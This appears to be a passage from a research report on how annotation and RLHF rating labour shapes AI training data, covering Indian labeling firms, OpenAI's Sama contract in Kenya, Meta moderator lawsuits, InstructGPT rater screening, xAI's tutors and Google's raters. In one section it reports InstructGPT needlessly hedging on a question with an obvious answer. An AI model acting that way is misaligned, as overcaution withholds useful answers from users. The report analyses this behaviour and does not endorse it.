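The Indian firms checked labels in three stages. Quality analysts, whom this report calls reviewers, examined every label, with one analyst for every four or five annotators. A senior analyst or team lead then rechecked a random sample, and the project manager did a final check. According to Wang and colleagues, the data was usually about 98% accurate after these checks, and some firms pushed for no errors.

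That 98% is the firms' own estimate for the corrected data, and annotators may not have had to reach it themselves. It is little guide to how often annotators and reviewers disagreed. The client could receive the same figure whether annotators matched their reviewers on 80% of labels or 97%, as long as the reviewers overwrote the rest.

Reviewers also had little time. The annotator with the 65-image target said that quality analysts had to check 250 images a day, which is less than two minutes each. They also had little more experience than the people they corrected. Annotators typically became quality analysts after about six months, and one did so after three. Managers said that annotators usually stayed for 12 to 18 months, so few people would have been there long enough to remember the reasons for a guideline. When a project was late, some firms skipped the training and had newcomers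 learn by sitting beside an experienced colleague. Newcomers quickly pick up useful tricks this way, and presumably also a reviewer's unwritten preferences.

At the two centers that Chandhiramowuli and colleagues observed, whenever a reviewer changed an annotator's verdict, the center logged the original as the annotator's error. These errors determined the annotator's accuracy rate, which counted toward a performance score from 1 to 4, along with productivity and "goodwill". Managers judged goodwill by how compliant the annotator was, whether they helped teammates, and how often they asked for time off.

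This resembles Prendergast's model, in which the boss can only compare the worker's estimate with the boss's own. If the annotator was right and the checker wrong, the record still shows an annotator's error. The goodwill score also lets managers mark someone down for arguing.

In one case the researchers saw, the accuracy rate apparently affected what an annotator was willing to answer. The annotator, Teju, had to decide whether two products were the same, but couldn't tell whether one of them was a film or a video game. Her colleagues weren't sure either. One of them, Ram, advised her to skip it: "If our accuracy drops, they will call for a meeting and lecture us!"

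Skipping ambiguous tasks can raise an annotator's accuracy rate. Suppose an annotator matches the checker on 98% of 90 easy tasks and on half of ten ambiguous ones. The accuracy rate is about 93%, but it would be 98% if the annotator skipped the ambiguous tasks. The client would then see a higher score but get no human judgment on the tasks where it most needed one.

Annotators at these centers also helped one another, often tilting a screen toward a neighbor to ask for an opinion. On a project for cashierless shops, three or four of them once worked on a single bill, each following a different child through the store to see what went into the cart. Miceli and colleagues had found that annotators in Buenos Aires and Sofia mostly took questions to their superiors, so firms evidently differ. Consultation makes sense for settling what a child took off a shelf, but two neighbors who have conferred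 no longer provide independent evidence, and the centers recorded each verdict as one person's.

Vendors also use accuracy figures to win work. One of the centers checked every task on the cashierless project at its own expense, reported 99.5% accuracy to the client, and proposed that the client pay for dedicated checkers. Nati had a similar plan in Buenos Aires. She expected clients to buy more hours if they received data showing that the team's work was good. Clients should be a little cautious about figures that a vendor calculates as part of a sales pitch.

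### What clients can see

One annotator told Wang and colleagues about a client that rejected a set of roadside images because the team hadn't separated dry grass from gravel. The original guideline had not asked for this, and in some images the two were hard to tell apart. The annotator also thought the distinction was sometimes pointless, because a self-driving car would avoid a fence and so never reach the grass behind it. People dismissed this objection as laziness.

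The client may have had a good reason for wanting the distinction, but a manager who doesn't know the client's reasons will struggle to tell a useful technical objection from an excuse to do less work. Questions reached the client only if the annotators, reviewers and team leads couldn't resolve them, and the answers came back through the project lead. Of the 25 annotators, only one described a client adopting a suggestion, which was to add a magnifying-glass icon to the labeling software.

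The AI practitioners in the same study could not contact the annotators directly and knew little about who they were or how the vendor trained them. One practitioner's team hid test items among the ordinary tasks to find annotators who were struggling. It was also the only team that told annotators how their labels had improved the model.

The platform buyers whom Rothschild and colleagues interviewed had even less information about workers, and they used widely varying criteria to identify good ones. One regarded an approval rate above 95% on earlier tasks as good, another required at least 98%, and a third set the minimum at 99%. The minimum number of completed tasks ranged from 50 to 1,000. Buyers also recorded keystrokes, looked for suspicious answer patterns, and rejected work finished too quickly. Speed is a poor sign of carelessness in people who do this for a living, because they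 may be much faster than the researcher who timed the task.

Some buyers accepted work only if it matched the majority's answer, and others compared it with answers they had written themselves. Under the first method, a careful worker with a minority view can go unpaid. The second gives workers a reason to guess what the buyer thinks, as Prendergast's workers do with their boss. Rothschild and colleagues also noticed that buyers who were happy with their data didn't ask who had produced it, while unhappy buyers blamed the workers. Buyers who blame the workers may never discover that the instructions were at fault.

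AI labs don't have to filter workers this way. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, quotes a 2022 paper by Anthropic researchers who hired raters on Mechanical Turk. The researchers chose the most prolific raters and did not filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. By 2024, when it released Claude 3, Anthropic was using outside platforms to engage and manage its data workers. Unless Anthropic's contracts set the rule, those platforms now decide whether to keep a rater who often disagrees with others.

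### Power and personal background

Miceli and colleagues object to research that treats annotators' personal biases as a major cause of skewed labels. In their account, clients choose the categories and several layers of staff enforce them, so annotators have little room for their own views. Wang and colleagues came to a similar conclusion about the Indian firms. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026), a paper on annotation workshops, also notes that small groups of researchers and AI practitioners write most categories and instructions.

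*How Data Workers Shape Datasets*, a 2025 article on computer vision, focuses more on the workers and their positionality, meaning how a person's background and social position affect what they notice and how they interpret it. Clients often expect data workers to be fast and objective, but the article argues that workers bring biases into the data that go beyond correct and incorrect answers.

Both the client's instructions and the annotators' backgrounds influenced the face-labeling project. The client set seven ethnicity categories, and the annotators assigned each face to one. They also chose the keywords, which left much more room for their backgrounds to influence the labels. The balance between the two influences probably depends mostly on how much the instructions leave open.

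The fieldwork supports the claim that hierarchy shapes labels, but not that it matters more than background, because none of these studies compared the two effects. In one passage Miceli and colleagues make only the weaker claim that power relationships are "as problematic as individual subjectivities". They chose firms with clear hierarchies and vulnerable workers partly because they expected power to be easier to observe there. To compare the effects, researchers could give the same images to people from different backgrounds, under two sets of instructions, and see whether the labels change more with the people or with the instructions.

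A firm's hiring can also hide how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels. The Sofia annotators were nearly all refugees from one region, and the Indian annotators had similar degrees. If members of such a team share a misconception, they will agree with one another, so their agreement score won't reveal it.

The research has a similar but milder weakness. Ding Wang of Google Research co-wrote the Indian interview study, the study of the two centers and the study of platform buyers. The three studies' findings fit together well, but they are less independent than if separate teams had done the studies.

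### From images to chatbot answers

Much of what these researchers describe isn't specific to images. A vendor could use the same targets, layers of review and error logs for preference comparisons, and NVIDIA's vendors did use several layers of review. BehanBox, an Indian news outlet, includes AI rating in its account of data work. It reports that vendors act as supervisors and that workers have little idea who receives the final product. Raters who don't know who the client is can't easily guess what the client prefers, but they can still learn what their reviewers prefer.

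Some of the pressures may be stronger in chatbot work. A reviewer who corrects an image label can point to the car that is missing a box, but one who overturns a rater's choice between two answers may simply prefer the other answer. If the vendor logs changed verdicts as the Indian centers did, the rater still gets an error. Two minutes may be enough to check an image, but two long answers take longer to read, so a rushed reviewer might judge them by length or formatting.

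Other pressures may be weaker. The gas station team needed a single set of categories, whereas a lab collecting preferences can ask for several independent opinions, as NVIDIA did. A well-paid specialist can also argue with a reviewer at less risk than a refugee who earns a few cents or dollars per picture. Many data workers have no team lead. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) reports that most data workers use microtask platforms, where they count as independent providers.

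All the visits to firms took place before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. More importantly, none of these studies compared the labels people submitted with what they privately thought. We can learn from interviews that a quality analyst tries to guess the client's wishes, but not how many chatbot comparisons change as a result, or whether the changes favor longer, friendlier or more cautious answers.

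Vendors may already have some of the missing data. If they log changed verdicts, a lab could ask for both the rater's original entry and the reviewer's version of each rating, and check which kinds of answers reviewers tend to overturn. This would reveal filtered dissent but not deference, because a deferential rater changes the answer before entering it.

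## OpenAI and Sama in Kenya: how money and instructions changed on the way down

In November 2021, OpenAI began sending what would total tens of thousands of text passages to Sama, a San Francisco vendor with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India. In *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, Perrigo (2023), a journalist at TIME, traced this chain from the lab's payment to the workers' payslips. He reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies and interviewed four Sama employees, who stayed anonymous to protect their jobs.

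OpenAI bought labels from Sama to build a filter, because GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, had learned from web text and was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks. Sama's workers labeled passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, and OpenAI used the labels to train the filter, which it later built into ChatGPT. OpenAI said the work also helped it remove such text from training data.

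These were not preference comparisons. The workers' job was to apply OpenAI's definitions of harmful text, provided they could find out what those were.

### The price and the wage

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama worth about $200,000 in total and agreed to pay it $12.50 an hour. Around three dozen people worked in three teams, one for each subject. Most were junior labelers with a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for meeting targets such as accuracy and speed. Perrigo puts their take-home pay at $1.32 an hour, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded every target. Quality analysts could make up to $2 an hour.

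The $1.32 hourly figure is approximate. The salary and bonus come to $240 a month before tax, or $1.33 an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts, but most months have more than 20 working days. The comparison with OpenAI's price is more reliable. OpenAI paid about six times the take-home pay of the best-paid analysts and about nine times that of the junior labelers. Sama replied that workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax, which would make the price between three and nine times the wage. It declined to say which jobs paid near the top of that range.

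Sama also said that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders who worked only on this project. Wages were probably a small part of the price. If Sama had one analyst for every four labelers, as some of the Indian firms did, an hour of labeling at the top of TIME's pay ranges would cost $1.94 in take-home pay, including the analyst's share. Even if everyone earned the most that Sama mentioned, it would cost less than $5. The rest had to cover taxes, benefits, team leaders, counselors, offices and any profit, but Sama gave no breakdown.

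The size of the contracts is harder to reconcile with the other figures. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, which three dozen people working full shifts would use up in about ten weeks, yet the contracts were due to run until about November 2022. Perhaps the companies did not intend the teams to work full-time for OpenAI all year. OpenAI did not pay the full amount because the work ended early, and it put the contracts' value at about $150,000.

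### Two accounts of the daily quota

Three employees told Perrigo that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. The table shows what each account would mean, assuming OpenAI paid for all nine hours and workers took no breaks.

| | Workers' account | Sama's account |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Average time per passage | 2.2 to 3.6 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
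| OpenAI's payment per passage | $0.45 to $0.75 | $1.61 |
| Lowest take-home pay per passage | 5 to 8 cents | 19 cents |

Passages ranged from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs four minutes to read 1,000 words, before deciding on a label. If the workers' figures are right, a labeler with many long passages would have had to skim, but if Sama's are right, there was time to read nearly all of them properly.

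Both accounts could be sincere, since managers may have planned for 70 passages while team leads asked for more, or the three teams may have had different targets. OpenAI said it set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. If so, the pressure to work fast came from Sama, and OpenAI may not have known how little time workers had to label each passage.

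The commission for speed and accuracy added only about $1 per shift for a junior labeler who exceeded every target. But in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, even a small bonus for measured work draws effort away from careful reading, and $1 mattered to people earning less than the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist, then $1.52 an hour.

Perrigo reports no error rates or agreement scores, so this evidence doesn't show how accurate the labels were. A labeler can work under a harsh quota and still get most passages right. In a later comparison with its competitor Scale AI, Sama advertised an acceptance rate above 99% across 10 billion data points a month. That rate counts the labels clients accepted, which can include wrong labels they didn't notice.

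The companies and the workers also disagreed about counseling. OpenAI said its "previous understanding" was that Sama offered individual sessions, limited workers' exposure to explicit content, and let them opt out without penalty. That understanding seems to have rested on what Sama had told it. All four employees said that sessions were rare because of the pressure to be productive, and two said they could only attend group sessions. Sama said that individual and group sessions were available at any time.

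In early March 2022, a worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence, because the text was ambiguous about consent. Her question apparently reached the client, unlike many of the Indian annotators' questions. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply, and OpenAI declined to comment. Sama had told its workers in late February that the project was ending, which might explain the lack of a reply. Without an answer, the worker had to use her own interpretation or guess OpenAI's.

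### The image project

In February 2022, Sama began a pilot for a separate OpenAI project to collect images of harmful content. It delivered a sample of 1,400 images, for which OpenAI paid $787.50, or about 56 cents each. According to a billing document, some of the images belonged to a category that is illegal under US law. Within weeks, Sama canceled all its work for OpenAI, eight months early.

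Sama said the original agreement did not mention illegal content, and that OpenAI sent "additional instructions" referring to "some illegal categories" only after the work had begun. The team in East Africa then raised concerns with executives, who ended the pilot immediately. Sama added that the staff who dealt with OpenAI had not put the request through the proper channels. It dismissed the people involved and introduced new rules for vetting sales.

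OpenAI said that it never intended Sama to collect images in the illegal category and that it instructs its own employees to avoid such material. When Sama reported that it had tried to collect some, OpenAI replied that there had been a miscommunication and that it did not want them. OpenAI first confirmed that the images it had received included the illegal category, but in a second statement it said it could not confirm this because it had not opened the files. It may have been repeating Sama's description the first time.

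The two companies agree that Sama's staff worked to an instruction that OpenAI says it never meant to give, but they disagree about where the change happened. Sama says that OpenAI widened the request and that Sama's client-facing staff let it through, while OpenAI says that someone misunderstood the request. Both accounts could be partly true, though this is only a guess. A lab that sorts harmful images needs a list of categories, including the ones it doesn't want, and a vendor that received this list without a clear explanation might take it as an order for everything on it.

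An outsider would need the original agreement, the additional instructions and the messages in which Sama's staff passed them on to choose between the versions. Perrigo quotes the companies' descriptions of the instructions, but not the instructions themselves. The billing document records what Sama delivered, which may differ from what OpenAI requested. OpenAI says it never looked at the images, and nobody else could lawfully inspect any illegal ones to check how Sama had classified them. Both companies also had strong legal and commercial reasons to blame the mistake on someone else.

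If Sama's account is right, the objection came from the team closest to the work, after people higher up had accepted the request. So workers in a hierarchy don't always defer, especially when an instruction is plainly wrong. A questionable definition of hate speech would be much less likely to provoke an objection.

The reason for the cancellation also changed as it was passed down to workers. Workers recalled a meeting in which human resources staff said Sama no longer wanted to expose employees to such content. All four employees also said managers had blamed an earlier TIME investigation, published on February 14, 2022, into Sama's work for Facebook. Three days later, Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. The timing fits the managers' explanation, but it doesn't rule out the image project as a cause.

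Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects without the $70 bonus, which had made up more than a quarter of a junior labeler's combined basic pay and bonus. Others lost their jobs. After that, an employee with doubts about a client's request would have had good reason to worry about the consequences of raising them.

### Who employed Facebook's moderators?

Sama also employed content moderators in Nairobi to review Facebook posts for Meta. These moderators, a separate group from the workers who labeled text for OpenAI, have asked Kenyan courts to decide whether a client is responsible for people it hires through a vendor. US lawsuits over contractor status raise a related question.

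Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* describes the two main employment cases. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Meta and Sama in May 2022, alleging human trafficking, poor mental health support and union busting. In March 2023, more than 180 other moderators sued over losing their jobs when the moderation work moved from Sama to another vendor, Majorel. The EastAfrican's *Kenyan court rules Meta can be sued over layoffs by contractor* (2024) reports their claim that they were dismissed for organizing a union and then blacklisted at Majorel. ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court* notes that Meta and Sama have defended their employment practices.

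Meta argued that it was a foreign company outside the reach of Kenyan courts and that Sama was the employer. In June 2023, Judge Byram Ongaya of the labor court disagreed. He called Meta the principal employer and Sama its agent, foreman and manager, according to Nation's *Inside the intriguing fight for Meta content moderation jobs*.

The judge relied heavily on how the moderators received their instructions. In the ruling (Kenya Law, 2023), he accepted that Meta's software assigned moderators their tasks one at a time, set their handling times and accuracy targets, and tracked how long they worked, including bathroom breaks. The results affected their pay. The moderators also said that a tool for blurring disturbing images slowed them down and led to wrong decisions, for which they were penalized.

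On this account, Meta controlled the work it outsourced much more directly than OpenAI said it had controlled its own. When software delivers the client's targets straight to the worker, the vendor has less room to change them, and the client has a harder time arguing that the pressure came entirely from the vendor.

On September 20, 2024, the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's two appeals against earlier decisions, so the moderators could sue it in Kenya. In Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), the judges held that whether Meta employed the moderators was a question of fact for a full hearing. In a separate decision, the court set aside Ongaya's orders because he had made final findings at a preliminary stage, as The Citizen's *Court of Appeal rules Facebook owner can be sued in Kenyan courts* explains. No judgment in force therefore establishes that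 Meta employed the moderators.

Progress since then has been slow. The labor court refused to pause the case while Meta appealed to the Supreme Court, according to Mwananchi's *Kenyan judge declines to suspend case against Facebook*. The court postponed rulings expected in February 2026, and in April it ordered senior officials linked to Meta and its contractors to testify, as Capital Business' *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* (2026) reports. Their testimony could show how instructions and targets passed between the companies. The dispute over who should answer for the moderators' mental health was still going on in mid-November, according to Ngugi's *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (2026).

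Another suit, by 30 former moderators, bears more directly on deference. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that one of them accuses Meta and Sama of dismissing anyone who did not obey. This is an allegation, and even if a court upheld it, the judgment would not show how many moderation decisions had changed because of the dismissals.

### Sama's liquidation

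Sama announced in January 2023 that it would stop doing content moderation and text work to focus on labeling images and video. It kept Meta as a client. In April 2026, Meta ended a major contract and Sama announced 1,108 layoffs in Nairobi, as Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026) reports. Meta had been Sama's largest client, according to WeeTracker's *How Losing One Client Suddenly Collapsed 1000+ Jobs In Kenya’s AI Hub* (2026).

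*Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, November 9, 2026) reported, based on a letter to Sama's creditors, that the company was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed lawsuits. Legal costs may well have contributed, but the loss of its largest client seven months earlier is an obvious alternative explanation, and each may have made the other worse.

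Sama's liquidation makes it more important whether Meta was also an employer of the moderators. If they win and Sama has little money left, Meta may be the only company from which they can collect substantial damages. The liquidation could also make the image dispute even harder to resolve, because Sama's copies of OpenAI's instructions may be lost when the company closes.

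## Labs that manage raters closely: OpenAI's InstructGPT and xAI's tutors

OpenAI worked much more closely with some of its raters than with Sama's teams. In March 2022, it published its paper on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF. The raters on that project could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. That same month, a Sama worker's question about an ambiguous story got no recorded reply. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, later went further by directly employing the raters for its chatbot Grok. It calls these raters tutors.

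Both labs wrote their own instructions and dealt with the raters themselves, so vendors can't explain whatever distortion remained.

### Four tests for forty contractors

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a team of about 40 contractors whom OpenAI found through Scale AI and Upwork, a site for freelancers. The researchers trained the contractors, wrote detailed instructions for each task, and revised any that proved confusing. They kept the team small to make communication easier.

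Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual or political passages, and ranked several model answers to the same prompt. The researchers labeled the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to spot sensitive speech. OpenAI asked this last question because it could not legally choose people by demographic group. The researchers chose subjectively among the candidates, using soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on comparisons, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers.

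OpenAI had good reason to test for agreement. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Scale AI's raters picked the best of four texts, guided by written instructions and about 100 examples from the researchers. They chose the same text as the researchers 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, compared with 25% for random guessing. When agreement is that low, a researcher can't easily tell whether a rater has different tastes, has misunderstood the task or isn't trying. The InstructGPT prompts were more varied and sometimes touched on controversial subjects, so the problem could have been worse with them.

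### How a screening test selects a taste

A test that keeps out careless candidates will also keep out some careful ones who disagree with the researchers. Suppose candidates judge 50 pairs of answers and pass if they match the researchers on at least 38 (these numbers are invented, and OpenAI's test was more flexible). All the candidates are equally careful, but they differ on one question of taste, such as whether a good answer should hedge, and their answer to it determines their choice in one pair in ten. The half who share the researchers' taste match them on 80% of pairs, and the other half match them on 70%.

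About 81% of candidates who share the researchers' taste would pass the test, compared with only 22% of the others. The test would screen out almost everyone who guesses at random, as intended. But it would also raise the share of people with the researchers' taste from 50% of the candidates to 79% of the team.

This change would affect the reward model's scores. When the choice between two answers depends on hedging, the original candidates would split evenly, and the reward model would score the answers about the same. The hired team splits 79 to 21. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gives the answer the researchers like a lead of about 1.3 points. The raters all report their honest opinions and defer to no one, so asking them privately what they think would not reveal a problem.

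The raters who took OpenAI's test agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, less than the 77.3% for untested raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired the untested group from the same vendors and used none of its ratings for training. If the test had made OpenAI's team more uniform, we might expect its members to agree more often than untested raters, so this result is evidence against a selection effect. The evidence is weak because the test in the invented example would raise agreement between two raters by only 1.6 points. Such an effect would be completely hidden if the untested raters happened to see slightly easier pairs.

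The researchers also checked whether InstructGPT had merely learned its own raters' quirks. The untested group preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's about as often as the tested team did. This is reassuring about the overall improvement, but the choice was an easy one, with the team preferring the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time. People with quite different views on hedging could still agree that InstructGPT was better.

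In another check, OpenAI divided its raters into five groups, trained reward models on four of them, and used the models to predict the fifth group's choices. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for raters whose choices they had trained on. This small drop suggests that no single group's habits dominated. The check can't detect a taste that the screening test selected for, since that taste would be common in all five groups.

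### Whose preferences InstructGPT learned

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged this limitation, writing that the raters' preferences depended partly on the instructions, on who gave them, and on "the context in which they received them (as a paid job)". The researchers' preferences also influenced the training, because they wrote the guidelines and settled difficult cases. So did the choices of OpenAI's customers, who supplied most of the prompts for the comparisons. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waitlist that had begun with its own employees. The researchers did not claim that any of these groups was the right one to learn from.

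Nineteen InstructGPT raters, fewer than half of the total, answered an anonymous survey. The largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American at 17%. All 19 said the instructions were clear, and 17 said the pay was fair, but unhappy raters may have been less likely to respond. The Sama employees who spoke to TIME described their work very differently.

Clear instructions can still have unwanted effects. InstructGPT sometimes hedged when a question had an obvious answer. Asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there were too many unpredictable factors to know. The researchers suspected this was partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, meaning a willingness to admit uncertainty. Raters may therefore have favored answers that hedged, and the reward model learned to do the same.

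This explanation of how a lab's instruction affected a chatbot's behavior is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by giving other raters different instructions. If the researchers were right, the raters took a reasonable request further than intended. That misunderstanding didn't require a vendor, though a vendor could have made it worse.

The collection method offered little protection against such mistakes. A rater ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons. To save money, OpenAI had only one person label most comparisons. If that person overvalued hedging, all 36 comparisons could be biased in the same way, with no second rater's ranking to check them against.

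Close contact with raters did have advantages. At first, the researchers asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how people would use the answer. The researchers replaced the question with more specific ones, such as whether an answer contained violent content, whereas a vendor with a quota to fill might have let its raters keep guessing.

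*Structured Like a Language Model* (2022), a critical essay on InstructGPT, remarks that OpenAI's description of how it trained its raters could have been about the language model. The comparison is apt in one respect, because OpenAI picked both the raters and the model's answers partly by how well they matched someone else's judgments. It is also a bit unfair, since any employer explains a job to new staff.

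### Tutors who know what the owner thinks

The InstructGPT raters had to learn the researchers' tastes from guidelines and chat messages. xAI's tutors could also read what Musk posted online.

In February 2025, Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on 'woke'* described the tutors' work, based on internal documents and conversations with seven current and former employees. Tutors practiced on prompts such as whether it is possible to be racist against white people. In a training document, xAI told them to look out for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". According to a summary of the article in *Grok AI*, a blog post from The Pratt Perspective, xAI wanted the answer to the question about racism against white people to be "a hard yes". One worker said the general idea seemed to be to train "the MAGA version of ChatGPT".

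Other instructions were less one-sided. CBS News, drawing on the same investigation, reports that Grok was not supposed to "impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias" or claim that both sides of a debate had merit when they did not. Each rule is sensible by itself, but a tutor who applies them has to decide which debates have only one reasonable side, and Musk has already publicly taken a side on many political questions.

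In the yes-men example from earlier in this report, the more precisely the worker knows the boss's opinion, the less the worker relies on their own evidence. A hint about that opinion with an error variance of 1 gets 80% of the weight. If the variance falls to 0.1, the weight rises to 98%, and if the worker knows the opinion exactly, their own evidence gets no weight. This applies to tutors only if they expected the people checking their work to share Musk's views or enforce them, and only on subjects where Musk has a known opinion, which would exclude most questions about code or chemistry.

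In this report's sense, a tutor defers when the guidelines don't settle a question and the tutor answers as Musk would. Following a written political rule is not deference, because xAI is entitled to decide how Grok should answer, and a tutor who applies its standard reports what xAI asked for. Labels produced either way look the same from the outside. They might also look the same to xAI, which could then mistake its owner's opinions for the independent judgment of hundreds of people.

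The reporting doesn't establish how often this happened. Seven people are a small part of a workforce that later lost at least 500 in a single round of layoffs. The worker's remark about MAGA shows what one person believed the company wanted. A rater needs such a belief to defer to the company, but the remark doesn't show whether that worker, or anyone else, changed a rating because of it.

Grok's answers can't settle the matter either. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, Times reporters put 41 political questions to versions of Grok and found that xAI had repeatedly adjusted it toward conservative positions, sometimes after Musk complained. But the reporters recreated those versions by changing the system prompt, the text xAI places before every conversation. xAI could therefore shift Grok's politics in an afternoon without involving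 its tutors.

In 2025 Musk also asked users of X for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" to train Grok on. Axios reported that the replies included Holocaust denial and that xAI did not respond to its request for comment. According to CBS News, nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies. Musk says he wants Grok to be politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". Tutors who took that aim seriously would have had a reason to resist his other hints.

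### Layoffs and the move to specialists

On September 12, 2025, xAI emailed its generalist tutors that it was reducing their number, and it laid off at least 500 people. Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025) relays Business Insider's account of the layoffs. When Reuters asked for comment, xAI pointed to a post on X saying it was hiring in many fields and planned to make its team of specialist tutors ten times larger.

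That plan may not have lasted. In *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure*, Miller (2026) reported in June that the company had paused hiring specialists for Grok but was still recruiting for other departments.

The move to specialists could reduce deference, whatever xAI's motive for it, because specialists can appeal to professional standards and Musk's posts would rarely help them decide something like which of two proofs is correct. But the tutors who stayed had just seen hundreds of colleagues lose their jobs by email on a Friday night. Even if those layoffs had nothing to do with anyone's opinions, they would make a cautious person hesitate to argue with a manager.

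### Which distortions need a vendor

Close management reduces instruction drift more than any other distortion. The InstructGPT raters got their instructions from the people who wrote them and could ask what they meant. xAI's political guidance also came from the company itself, so if it was slanted, there was no vendor to blame, unlike in the dispute over Sama's images. Drift can still occur, as the trouble with hedging suggests, but at fewer points in the chain.

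A lab without a vendor also avoids team leads who gain by hiding problems from the client. This advantage is less certain at xAI, because its many hundreds of tutors need managers. Those managers may also want to show their superiors good figures.

Low effort doesn't depend much on who employs the rater. OpenAI's tests would have excluded people who guessed at random, but someone can pass a test and get careless later. Because only one rater judged most comparisons, OpenAI couldn't routinely detect carelessness by comparing raters' answers.

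A lab that hires its own raters can filter out dissent before any labeling begins. If its screening test rejects someone with a minority opinion, that person never produces a label, whereas a vendor's log may preserve a minority opinion that a reviewer overwrote. OpenAI could have estimated how much dissent it lost by having some rejected candidates rate the same pairs as the raters it hired.

Raters may defer more to a lab that manages them closely. Raters in a chat room with the researchers get much better hints about which answers the lab prefers than raters who don't know who the client is, and xAI's tutors knew both the company and its owner. So a lab that removes the vendor gets ratings that better reflect what it wants. This helps if the lab wants its standard applied consistently, but not if it hopes to learn something it doesn't already believe.

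### What labs disclose about their raters

OpenAI's 2022 paper gave the number of raters, the tests they took, the approximate cutoffs and long excerpts from the instructions. Labs now publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average was about 41, down from 58 the year before, although several indicators were also stricter in 2025.

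Three of the twelve indicators on data acquisition concern the people who make or label data. They cover the sources of the data, the instructions the company gave, and the workers' pay, protections and location. xAI met none of the twelve, OpenAI one, Anthropic three, Google and Meta four each, and IBM all of them. Low scores reflect a lack of public information, not necessarily bad treatment of workers.

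OpenAI got its one point for describing its web crawler. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the index's record for the model o3, lists "Not disclosed" for all three indicators about data workers. Anthropic also scored zero on these three for Claude 4. According to Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company said that it used internal teams and various vendors, and that further details were proprietary. It has wellbeing standards for vendors that supply crowd workers, but the index found no information on what those workers earn. Anthropic had published instructions for raters in earlier research, but it received no credit for them because it was unclear whether they were still in use.

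A company could have earned the point on pay and protections just by stating that it didn't know how its data workers were treated. That might well be true of a lab that buys labeling through several tiers of vendors.

Legal requirements have added little so far. Maynard explains in a blog post on Grok 4.5 that the EU's AI Act requires companies to publish a summary of the content used to train a general-purpose model, on a standard template. The part of xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* (2026) that covers text refers to "data from users and contractors". Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 is about as brief and refers to "data-labeling services and paid contractors".

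The index's three indicators omit much of what matters for deference, including how a lab or vendor selects raters, how closely raters must agree with a reviewer, and what happens to those who don't. IBM could get full marks without disclosing any of this, while OpenAI described in detail how it selected raters in 2022.

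## Google's raters and their outside employers

Google has used people to check its search results since at least 2005, and it now also has people judge the answers of Gemini, its chatbot. Unlike xAI's tutors, these raters work for outside companies, some of which hire through other companies. Google says it has more than 10,000 search raters worldwide, but the number of raters who work on its AI products isn't public. Shannon Wait, an organizer with the Alphabet Workers Union (Alphabet is Google's parent company), estimates that there are up to 12,000, spread across seven to ten contractors (Fraizer, 2025, *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*). SOMO, a Dutch research group, links Google to 15 data-work vendors, though some may not rate answers.

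### From Google to the staffing agency

Reporters and union researchers have described one of these vendors, the Hitachi subsidiary GlobalLogic, in some detail. In May 2023 it started its first 25 "super raters" on Google's AI products. Super raters usually have a master's degree or a doctorate, and their work includes grading and rewriting AI answers. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and when that wasn't enough it turned to staffing agencies. The Christian Science Monitor reported in June 2024 that about 90 outside contractors had been recruiting raters, many of them competing for GlobalLogic's contracts.

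A Gemini rating could involve Google, GlobalLogic, an agency such as Digitive or Cynet, and the rater. Fraizer reports that GlobalLogic paid generalists from $16 an hour and super raters $20 or more, while agency workers got about two-thirds of their coworkers' wages after the agency took its cut. Two people judging the same kind of answer could therefore earn different pay and would have to complain to different employers.

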